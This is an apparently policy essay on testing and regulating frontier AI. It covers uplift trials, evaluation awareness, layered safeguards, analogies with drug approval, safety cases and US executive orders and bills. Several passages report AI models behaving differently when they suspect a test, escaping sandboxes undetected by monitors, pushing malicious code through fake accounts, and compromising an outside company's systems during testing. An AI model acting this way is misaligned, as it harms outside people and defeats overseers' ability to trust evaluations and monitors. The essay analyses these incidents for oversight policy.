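Even a perfect test score shows only what a model can do. Human trials come closer to measuring what people will achieve with it. Researchers randomly give some novices a model and others only the internet, then compare how many complete a task that stands in for a dangerous one. Success is rare, so small trials often miss large effects. If 5% of novices succeed without the model and 10% with it, a trial with 100 people in each group has only about a 25% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Raising that chance to 80% would take more than 400 people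 in each group. A report of "no significant difference" from the smaller trial is weak evidence that the model is safe. The participants are also less determined than a terrorist, and better models are usually on sale by the time the results appear.

Researchers ask experts to estimate hazards that nobody can test in a trial. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 biosecurity experts and 22 people with strong forecasting records. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match top virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most expected that ability to arrive after 2030, but tests then showed that an existing model already had it.

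Lewis and colleagues defended expert judgement with the example of horse racing, where the final odds closely match the results over the long run. But bettors see thousands of races and lose money when they are wrong, whereas no expert has seen an epidemic caused with the help of AI. The forecasters' mistake about timing doesn't prove that their 1.5% estimate is also wrong, but the timing is the only part of their answer that anyone has been able to check.

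Quantitative risk models combine these kinds of evidence much as an event tree does. In December 2025 SaferAI, a research organisation, published nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Each breaks an attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they try, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. Human experts, and language models simulating experts, translated benchmark scores into estimates of those quantities. A computer then drew thousands of random combinations of values to produce a range of possible losses.

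An explicit model of the hazard lets critics see which assumption affects the answer most, but the range it produces deserves less trust. Suppose the model multiplies five quantities that experts have estimated, and each estimate could be wrong by a factor of three. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the total is typically off by a factor of about 12. If the experts share a blind spot and all err in the same direction, the total is off by a factor of 3^5, or 243. Language models trained on similar text are quite likely to share blind spots, so consulting many of them adds less than it seems to.

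Reviewers of the Reactor Safety Study had a published report to criticize, but the American government is building a classified benchmark for models' cyber abilities under Executive Order 14409. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch errors. There are good reasons to keep some attack methods secret, but the government could still let outsiders with security clearances check the work, as the federation proposes.

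### When a model recognises a test

All these methods assume that a model behaves in tests as it does in use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. In 96% of cases in one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it acts as intended).

A model that considers whether it is in a test may not believe that it is, and a model that does believe it may behave no differently. But the rule of three works only if the trials resemble real use. Suppose a model does nothing harmful in 1,000 test runs. Normally this would put its failure rate below 0.3%. But if the model considered in 96% of the runs that it might be in a test, only 40 runs are free of that suspicion, and on their own they put the rate below about 7.5%. At that rate of suspicion, testers would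 need 25,000 runs to get 1,000 without it and return to 0.3%. Even this assumes the model reveals every suspicion.

How much it matters that a model suspects it is being tested depends on whether the suspicion changes its behaviour, and there is little evidence on that. In its audits, Anthropic examined its models' internals for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice, and found them in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little idea of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

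In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task that tempted them to cheat, and sometimes added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. If they hold up more widely, a test that Fable 5.2 recognises as a test could understate its cheating about fivefold.

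A model that suspects a test everywhere, including in real use, can be more dangerous as a result. In July 2026 an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, took part in an AISI security exercise with its safeguards off and internet access on. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that it took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reran the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on bad grounds, that its targets were simulated too.

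Newer models have behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The improvement would be reassuring if it came from better training, but not if the models had become better at spotting tests. For now, regulators should follow Järviniemi and colleagues' recommendation to count bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model thought it was in a simulation. They should give much less weight to good behaviour from a model that suspected a test.

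Testers can try to make their tests more realistic, and AISI has built a tool that imitates the settings in which companies use models. This may not help for long, since models get better at noticing what is artificial as their general ability improves.

### Which layers around a model can fail together

Because the estimates are this uncertain, safety depends heavily on having separate layers of protection. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into audits before release, monitoring during use and investigation after an incident. All three can rely on the reasoning that a model writes down as it works, so they may not be separate layers.

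That reasoning is becoming less informative. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties oversight relies on are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to a Chinese news report on their results, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing any steps. The best previously tested model could solve only six-minute problems this way. As models do more without writing it down, auditors, monitors and investigators have less to examine.

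The same tests show how one layer of protection can hide the weakness of another. In a simulated escape from the least protected sandbox, Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs. When it did try, it escaped without alerting a monitor 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It therefore escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs, but that figure could rise to about 45% if a user found a way to stop the refusals.

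Using one AI model to watch another can also protect less than it appears to. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared 27 versions of a program that different people had written separately from the same specification. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because the programmers found the same parts hard. Two models from one company share much of their training data and have more in common than those programmers did.

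The way to look for shared causes is to pick a single event and ask what it would leave standing:

| Event | Layers it can defeat together | Layers that may still work |
|---|---|---|
| The model behaves well only when it suspects a test | Pre-release tests, safety training, any safeguard that the company relaxed because of good test results | Limits on network access, monitoring of actions |
| A user disguises a harmful request as a harmless one | The model's refusals, filters trained on similar examples | Identity checks, defences outside the company |
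| A configuration error connects a test system to the internet | The sandbox, and any precaution that staff skipped because they trusted it | Live monitoring, separate network controls |
| Thieves copy the model's parameters | Refusals, filters, identity checks, monitoring, the power to switch the model off | Defences outside the company |

Theft of a model's parameters defeats nearly all of an AI company's safeguards at once, much as the tsunami disabled the generators, because those safeguards run on the company's own computers. Publishing the parameters has the same effect. The safeguards that remain are run by others, such as firms that screen orders for genetic material and software makers that repair flaws.

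Unlike a tsunami, attackers look for faults that several layers of protection share, and can reuse a fault once they find it. Testers at the UK's AI Security Institute search for "universal jailbreaks", general methods of getting past a model's safety rules. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government announcement, reported that the time needed to find one had risen from minutes to several hours in one model generation. The testers still found some way past the safeguards of every system they tested. A safeguard that stops 99% of ordinary attempts may therefore stop very few attempts by people who have learned a universal jailbreak.

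AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI responded to the July incident with tighter control of internet access, live monitoring of tests and a review of how it designs them. In a later account of the incident, AISI (2026) said that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Companies could apply the same principle to the models their own staff use. If a company adjusts every safeguard according to its capability tests, a low score weakens all of them at once. At least one strong barrier, such as restricted network access, should therefore stay in place for every frontier model, whatever its score.

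## Requiring proof of safety before release

A strong barrier around every model limits the damage when a test is wrong, but a regulator still has to decide what a developer must show before anyone outside the company can use the model. Medicines regulators have long dealt with this question. They make the seller pay for clinical trials and keep the product off the market until the results satisfy them.

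### How the burden of proof moved to the seller

Until 1938, American officials had to catch dangerous drugs after they went on sale. In 1937, a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about 100 people. The next year, Congress required companies to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. But if the FDA did not object within a set time, normally 60 days, the company could sell the drug.

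Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors also gave for morning sickness, exposed two gaps in that law. From the late 1950s it injured about 10,000 children in the womb, most of them in Europe. In the United States, an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept it off the market by repeatedly asking for more data, even though the law favoured the company by default. But the company had already given tablets to more than 1,000 doctors for what it called research. About 20,000 Americans took them, and at least 17 children had thalidomide injuries.

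The 1962 amendments reversed the default, so a new drug now stays off the market until the FDA approves it. They also made companies prove in controlled trials that a drug works, and put those trials under the FDA's supervision. Carpenter (2024) points out in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that the FDA had developed much of its method for judging effectiveness before the thalidomide crisis, while enforcing the 1938 law. Officials therefore already knew how to run the test Congress required, an advantage AI regulators lack.

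### What each trial phase can detect

Companies test a drug on animals first, then on people in three phases. The last column below comes from a count of drug programmes between 2011 and 2020 by the trade association BIO and two research firms.

| Phase | People | Main question | What a clean result rules out | Share that go further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100, usually healthy volunteers | What dose can people tolerate? | With 80 people, a side effect in more than 1 in 27 | 52% |
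| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Does the drug seem to work? | With 300 people, more than 1 in 100 | 29% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | Does it beat a placebo or the existing treatment? | With 3,000 people, more than 1 in 1,000 | 58% |

Regulators approved 91% of applications, but about 8% of the drugs that entered Phase 1 reached the market. Refusal is fairly rare because the trials have already eliminated most of the failures. Carpenter similarly argues that the main financial cost of this kind of regulation is the experiments rather than the final decision.

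Starting with a small trial limits how many people an unexpected harm can affect. In 2006, six healthy volunteers in London received the first human doses of an antibody called TGN1412, at one five-hundredth of the dose that had looked safe in animals. All six became critically ill but survived, and nobody outside the trial was in danger.

Even the largest trial phase misses rare effects. If a drug seriously harms 1 patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has only a 26% chance of including a single case, but a million later users would include about 100 cases. This is one reason regulators keep monitoring drugs after sale. A trial of any size can also miss dangers to people it excludes. For example, a trial of thalidomide that left out pregnant women would not have revealed the injuries to their children.

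### Approving a bad drug and refusing a good one

The FDA can mistakenly approve a drug that does not work or does more harm than good, or mistakenly refuse one that would have helped. Journalists and courts can find the victims of a mistaken approval, but patients who die without a drug the FDA refused usually never learn that it might have saved them. Officials therefore have a reason to be too cautious.

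Drug trials are conventionally designed to have a 2.5% chance of passing a useless drug and about a 20% chance of failing a good one. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, note that these error rates came from other industries, particularly manufacturing, and that nobody chose them for a specific disease. They propose choosing the rates that minimise expected harm to patients.

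A simplified version of their calculation shows what the conventional figures imply. Suppose half the drugs that reach the final trial work. The trial gives each drug a score, which averages 0 for useless drugs and 2.8 for good ones, with a standard deviation of 1. The FDA approves any drug above a cutoff. If approving a useless drug is k times as bad as refusing a good one, the best cutoff is

cutoff = 2.8/2 + ln(k)/2.8

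The conventional cutoff of 1.96 is best only if k is about 4.8. Other values of k give very different rules for the same trial:

| Approving a useless drug is | Chance of approving a useless drug | Chance of refusing a good one |
|---|---|---|
| About a fifth as bad as refusing a good one | 20% | 2.5% |
| Equally bad | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| 4.8 times as bad | 2.5% | 20% |
| 1,000 times as bad | About 1 in 18,000 | 86% |

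Montazerhodjat and Lo used American data on the burden of disease to estimate the harms, and also let the size of the trial vary. The optimal chance of approving a useless drug was 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, which is almost always fatal at an advanced stage, 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver, and 8.1% for heart disease caused by high blood pressure. For prostate cancer it was 1.2%, stricter than the conventional 2.5%, because patients with a milder disease have more to lose from side effects. The later journal version, by Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), uses the same method.

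The free-market Foundation for Economic Education argues that the study understates the harm of caution because it takes the supply of drugs as fixed, when expensive trials also discourage companies from developing drugs. That is a fair criticism, but trials also produce information that other companies and doctors can use, and Carpenter observes that companies would run fewer trials without a demanding regulator.

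The last row of the table is the relevant one for harms nobody can bound. If a mistaken approval is 1,000 times as bad as a mistaken refusal, the best rule rejects 86% of good products. Only a more informative test, not a stricter rule, can improve on that. The calculation also needs a starting estimate of how many candidates are good. *considering some anti bayesian arguments in the context of fda draft guidance* (2026) describes how the FDA treats such estimates as pre-study information rather than personal belief. A drug regulator can get that information from thousands of earlier candidates, but there have been only a few dozen frontier models.

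### The costs of delay and of haste

In the 1970s, critics of the 1962 amendments complained of a "drug lag". The pharmacologist William Wardell compared new drugs in Britain and the United States over the decade from 1962, and found that nearly four times as many were exclusive to Britain as to the United States. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated that the number of new drugs fell from more than 40 a year before the amendments to about 16 afterwards. He blamed the law, but new drugs became scarcer in Britain too, so the law probably explains only part of the drop.

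In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted deadlines. Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in 2008 that approvals bunched in the last two months before a deadline. The odds that regulators or companies later withdrew a drug for safety reasons were about five times as high for these drugs as for others. Few drugs were withdrawn, so the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.3 to 28. FDA staff disputed some of the data, and difficult drugs may simply take longer to review. Still, the finding suggests that giving an AI regulator only a few weeks to decide could be risky. If reviewers run out of time, the law should let them extend the review and require them to explain why.

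### Permission with conditions

The FDA has an option between full approval and refusal. Since 1992 it has granted accelerated approval to some drugs for serious diseases based on a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. For example, a cancer drug may shrink tumours within months, but it takes years to learn whether patients live longer. The company must finish the longer study after the drug goes on sale.

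Companies are often slow to complete the follow-up studies they promise. Carpenter cites a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to run follow-up studies. In a later group, more than 70% of the commitments were late. In 2011, the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth. A follow-up trial found no benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023. Congress now lets the FDA require that the follow-up trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

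The FDA can also restrict who gets a drug. It approved thalidomide in 1998 for a painful complication of leprosy, but required doctors, pharmacies and patients to register and women who could become pregnant to take regular pregnancy tests.

AI companies already restrict some models in a similar way. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI offers stronger abilities in cyber defence and the life sciences only to specialists and researchers it has vetted. This works as long as the model stays on the company's computers and the vetting is sound.

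Accelerated approval is harder to copy. Carpenter suggests that jailbreak tests could provide surrogate endpoints for AI, since researchers have used one model to find ways past another's safeguards, often in fewer than 20 attempts. But a surrogate is useful only if it predicts the real outcome. Doctors can check whether patients whose tumours shrink live longer. The same check for a model that might help cause an epidemic would require letting the harm happen, so the surrogate would remain unconfirmed. An AI regulator could at least make such approvals expire on a fixed date unless the developer has produced the promised evidence.

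### What approval would need in AI

Carpenter defines approval regulation as required experiments combined with a veto that depends on their results. A permit that a company gets by paying a fee or completing a form does not qualify. For approval regulation to work, the regulator has to identify the product and the company behind it, know that the company is developing it, and see the experiments and their results. The regulator also needs a known list of injuries to look for. It helps if there are only a few companies and they expect to need the regulator's approval again. Drug companies earn most of their profit from their newest products, so they have a strong reason to stay on good terms with the FDA.

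Frontier AI meets the conditions about companies fairly well. There are few leading developers, their computing needs are hard to hide, and each depends heavily on its next model. It meets those about experiments less well, because a regulator who sees a test result may not know whether the model recognised that it was being tested.

The list of injuries is the biggest problem. Officials can add up a drug's risks because they know the separate harms and can attach a probability to each:

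P(any serious harm) = P(liver damage only) + P(heart damage only) + P(both) + …

If the list of possible harms is incomplete, adding them up gives only a lower limit, and nobody knows how far the true total is above it. Carpenter calls this deep ambiguity. Each known harm also needs a range of estimates for its severity. Doctors can estimate how often liver damage leads to a transplant or death, but there are no comparable figures for AI systems taking over a power grid. A larger trial does not help, because it measures only the harms already on the list. Detailed disaster scenarios can add to the list, but Carpenter warns against the naive rule of choosing the most restrictive policy whenever someone can imagine the end of the world. Carpenter also wants each scenario to include how people would respond.

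A mistaken approval does less harm if the regulator can reverse it. The FDA can change a drug's label or withdraw the drug, and an AI regulator could similarly order a company to switch off a hosted model, though it could not recall open weights. Carpenter is more interested in whether governments can reverse the rules themselves. He expects AI rules to be easier to change than drug rules, because the compliance departments and professions that have grown up around the FDA hardly exist in AI. A government could therefore begin by making developers register their models, see how many evade the requirement and what it learns from the reports, and then decide whether to add a veto. *Certified Safe* (2024), which favours approval regulation, also sets out what governments should do before applying it to frontier models.

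That is sensible advice for harms that arrive gradually. But Carpenter himself notes that learning by experience has a limit, because the worst outcomes could leave conditions that are hard to escape.

### Where AI differs from a medicine

The FDA approves a drug for a stated use, and can do the same for software with a narrow purpose. *Certified Safe* notes that the FDA had approved more than 800 AI-enabled medical devices by May 2024. A general-purpose model has no comparable set of stated uses. But drug approval already allows some unlisted use, since American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other conditions and do so in about one prescription in five. An AI regulator could also require proof that a model does not enable a few named harms, whatever else people do with it.

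Drug trials also rely on every patient getting the same molecule, which lets statisticians pool the results. But an AI developer may change its model monthly, and customers can fine-tune it. Carpenter argues that if every variant counts as a new product, reviewers will have too many to examine and will miss dangerous ones, while if only the largest models count, some dangerous variants will escape review. The FDA partly solves this problem for AI medical devices by letting a company describe in advance the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. The company can then make those changes without a new application. The same approach could work for routine updates to a frontier model, but not for an update that unexpectedly adds a dangerous ability.

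AI can harm people who never use it, and this problem is harder to solve. A patient with pancreatic cancer who takes a drug approved on weaker evidence bears the risk and may benefit. When a company uses an AI model to write software faster, the company benefits, but attackers may use the same model against strangers in another country. Users' willingness to take risks can therefore justify a lenient standard for a cancer drug, but not for these harms. Medicine has a few similar cases, such as antibiotics, whose overuse breeds resistant bacteria that infect other people.

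The most serious difference between AI models and drugs is that a model can do harm before its release. A drug that fails its trials can be kept in storage, where it does nothing. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of an internal security test meant to supply evidence about their danger, and compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says the models were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could see their full abilities.

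Rules written for release can miss the period before it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law, covers externally deployed models but only some risks from internal use. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* goes further by requiring safeguards during development once a model reaches the "Critical" level of a dangerous ability, even if the company has no plans to release it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach that level, for cyber abilities.

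Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has divided a model's life into three stages that look a little like the phases of a clinical trial. 日本時事新聞 reports that models first run in isolation from the internet. Staff then use them with access to the internet, internal messages and the company's source code, and the public gets them last. Each move to the next stage requires a safety review. Unlike a Phase 1 trial, the first stage still carries some risk to outsiders. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours.

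Anthropic has added a waiting period before it uses a new model to improve future ones. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as promising not to use each new frontier model this way for the first 14 days after training. This gives researchers a little time to study the model first, though two weeks is very short compared with a drug trial.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes legal checks before training begins. Developers would at first have to notify the government of large training runs, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually get permission to start, as they would for a rocket launch. Because a model can't be tested before it exists, permission to train it has to rest on proof other than tests of the model itself.

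### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It divides a main claim into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. For example, a company that wants to let its staff use a new model for six months might claim that the model will not seriously damage outside systems in that time.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
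|---|---|---|
| The model cannot reach outside systems | Testers spent four weeks trying to get out and failed | A faulty setting that the testers did not try |
| If it gets out, a monitor notices within a minute | The monitor caught 490 of 500 planted attempts | The model hides real attempts better than testers hid the planted ones |
| Staff can stop it before serious damage | Staff stopped it within five minutes in all 20 drills | An attack that takes less than five minutes |

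The main claim holds if the first claim is true, or if the second and third both are. Setting out the argument this way lets a reviewer see where it is weak. If a monitor catches 98% of attempts and the model makes 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets past is 87%. Twenty successful drills cannot rule out a failure rate of up to about 15%. A reviewer can also ask whether one faulty setting could both let the model out and cut off the monitor.

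This form of proof suits AI better than a drug trial does in some respects. It can combine test results with engineering evidence about containment, it does not require a single product with a long record, and a company can update one part of it when something changes. It can also cover training, if the claim is about the barriers around the model rather than the finished model's behavior.

Nuclear operators have used safety cases for decades. In Britain the operator of a nuclear site must write one before building a reactor, take the plant's operating limits from it, and review it at least every ten years. Inspectors look for gaps in the argument and can withhold permission until the operator fills them. Inspectors took about five years to accept the reactor design for Hinkley Point C, longer than most AI models stay in commercial use.

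OpenAI began to adopt the method in the autumn of 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, proposes requiring developers to have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", but says they are hard to make as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power because new behaviour emerges at each level of ability. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* added safety cases to the company's process for moving models from research to release. OpenAI says it will halt training or withhold the model if the evidence falls short.

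However, the company still both writes the argument and judges it. An internal advisory group can check its decisions, and a committee of the board oversees them. A drug company also pays for its own evidence, but it does not decide whether that evidence is good enough. OpenAI seems to accept the need for an outside check before release, since it asked Congress in September for mandatory evaluations before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*).

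The main objection to safety cases is that the author knows the conclusion before starting, and an outside judge would not fully answer it. Software safety researcher Nancy Leveson has argued that engineers who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, when they should look for ways it could be unsafe. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case, finished the year before, had missed the fire hazard. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork.

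A trial protects against this partly because the company has to say in advance what result will count as success. A regulator could apply the same rule to safety cases by writing the main claim itself and requiring the developer to state, before testing, which results would stop the release. It could also pay a separate team to write the strongest case against release, and require the developer to answer it point by point. This would delay a developer with a good case by a few weeks, but it would also make a developer that had started from its conclusion defend it against people with no stake in the launch date.

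## The legal power to stop a release

An outside judge of a safety case can protect the public only if someone has the legal power to stop a release. How strict that power is depends on who holds it, how much evidence they need and what happens if they do nothing. Suppose an office can review 12 models a year and companies submit 20. The other eight go out unexamined if the office's silence counts as permission, but have to wait, however safe they are, if it counts as refusal.

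The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has one of the strongest powers of this kind. In an emergency, it can ground every aircraft of a type immediately, and the owners can challenge the order only afterwards. The agency doesn't always use this power when it could. After the first of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its 45-year life, or one every three years, if nobody fixed the software. The agency judged that a warning to pilots would be enough until Boeing had a fix. The second crash came in March 2019. China grounded the 737 MAX one day later, the European regulator two days later, and the FAA three days later.

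Congress has never passed a law that gives an official this kind of power over AI models. The Trump administration has relied instead on voluntary agreements and on laws that Congress wrote for other purposes.

### Executive Order 14409

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June. The director of the National Security Agency uses the order's classified cyber benchmark to decide which models are "covered frontier models". A developer may ask for this decision, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose trusted partners who will get early access. The 30 days come before those partners receive the model, so the public release may be some time after that period ends.

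Officials cannot refuse a release at any point in this process. If they are still undecided after 30 days, the developer can go ahead. Under the order, the section on frontier models also cannot be read as authorizing a mandatory licence or permit.

Tech Policy Press reports that a draft from May allowed a longer review, of up to 90 days. That draft too ruled out licensing, after some officials had publicly compared the plan to an "FDA for AI". Trump cancelled its signing. According to Fortune (2026), he told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead.

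The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies several ways the voluntary review could miss a dangerous model. A major developer might decline to take part, officials might define covered models too narrowly, or 30 days might be too short to find the danger. The benchmark also measures only cyber abilities, so the review would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking.

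### From voluntary review to licensing

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) described this as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5. Because a company can't easily tell which of its users are foreign, Anthropic had to withdraw the models from the public. Two weeks later, OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but at the government's request it first gave the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. By 8 July the administration had cleared a broad release.

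Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing. The think tank leans Democratic and is critical of the administration, but its claim is easy to check against what happened while the government was undecided. OpenAI held back the general release for 12 days and waited for permission, as a company would under a licence. No statute made it wait, though it had just seen a competitor lose its products. Two cases are a small sample, but in December *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) still described approval before release as, in effect, the administration's current approach.

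Just Security points out that the order could not lawfully have created a licensing system without authority from an existing statute or a new act of Congress, and that courts would quickly block an attempt to do so. Congress has already authorised export controls, and it exempted most export control decisions from the usual court review. A developer therefore has fewer ways to challenge this improvised use of export controls than it would have to challenge the decisions of an ordinary licensing agency.

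The details of the voluntary review are secret too. On 3 August a White House official told CBS News that the administration had finished the framework, but did not say what was in it. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists unknowns including which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the approvals "vibes-based" in remarks that PYMNTS reported.

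The reasons for keeping cyber tests secret do not apply to the procedure. Officials could publish who decides, how long they have, what a developer must hand over and how it can appeal, without revealing any test questions. Until they do, outsiders cannot tell whether two companies with similar models get similar treatment. The Center for American Progress imagines a president giving early access to one political party and not the other. It has no evidence that this has happened, but secret rules would make it hard to discover.

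### The case for a voluntary scheme

The administration mainly argues that the United States leads in AI because it has not burdened developers with rules. The order commits the administration to working with companies so that they can deploy the best and most secure technology quickly. A White House spokeswoman called this a "common-sense approach" that balances innovation and security, according to IAPP. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president has also said the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them.

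A voluntary scheme also has practical advantages. The order gave officials 60 days to design the framework, and they finished within a day or two of the deadline, whereas Congress has debated AI safety for years without passing a general law. Engineers may speak more openly to officials who are helping them find flaws than to officials who can fine them. GPT-5.6 was held back for less than two weeks, while approval of a new drug or reactor design can take years.

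The argument about innovation also applies to the administration's own actions, which makes it weaker than it looks. RANE (2026), a risk analysis company, warned that limiting releases and exports could slow American developers and help their Chinese rivals. OpenAI cooperated over GPT-5.6 but said that this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default. Axios said that case-by-case interventions without clear rules created major uncertainty for the industry. Developers can plan around a rule, even a strict one, only if they have seen it.

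Voluntary schemes are also easy to end. Trump rescinded President Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office, and a later president could rescind this one too.

### The September accord

On 29 September Trump signed another executive order and, with technology executives, a two-page accord. The order makes "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI in official documents, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026), but it changes no safety rules.

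The accord has more substance. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. They agreed that developers should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor, and make a board committee responsible for fixing any problems found. They also agreed that developers should keep their models from hacking other systems.

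None of this lets anyone outside a company stop a release. The accord creates no legal requirements now, though according to its text it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) describes the terms similarly in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

The government has since become more involved. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford, the White House SI Force had by early December given frontier developers until 31 December to hire their outside auditors. The deadline makes the promise more specific, but an auditor who finds a dangerous model still has no power to block its release.

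### Four proposals for a legal power

Three bills and a draft by Anthropic would each replace this arrangement with a statutory power. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. It is the only one of the three bills with sponsors from both parties. Senator Adam Schiff has introduced the MONITOR Act. Representative Lori Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, which she first introduced in July with Jay Obernolte, a Republican who has not formally joined the new version. Anthropic circulated its draft privately until Politico published it in October.

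| Proposal | What triggers a block | Main evidence | Who decides | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | The model seems unacceptably dangerous | Tests by government evaluators | Commerce Secretary | The release goes ahead after testing |
| MONITOR Act | The model has not received approval | Checks by independent verification organisations | New regulator in the Commerce Department | No release |
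| FRONTIER Act, revised | The model is dangerous, with no binding federal standards to define this | Checks by independent verification organisations | New regulator in the Commerce Department | The release goes ahead |
| Anthropic's draft | A foreseeable, imminent risk of a named kind of disaster | The Commerce Department's own case | Federal court | The release goes ahead |

The MONITOR Act is the only bill that requires permission, so it treats delay and doubt most strictly. Hashim, Irwin and Ford nevertheless consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest, because government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before the companies' own staff used them, as well as before release. That would cover incidents like those of July, when models did harm during internal tests. The bill would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, require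 human oversight of AI research and limit how quickly a developer's models gain abilities. In effect, the center could stop a company from fully automating its research, even if the company planned no release.

The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary a separate emergency power almost as soon as it became law. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes this power as a way to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger", alongside civil penalties for breaking the ordinary rules. Most other provisions would start 18 months after the bill became law. If Congress passed it in July 2027, the standards and routine testing would begin in January 2029, when developers will probably have replaced today's models several times.

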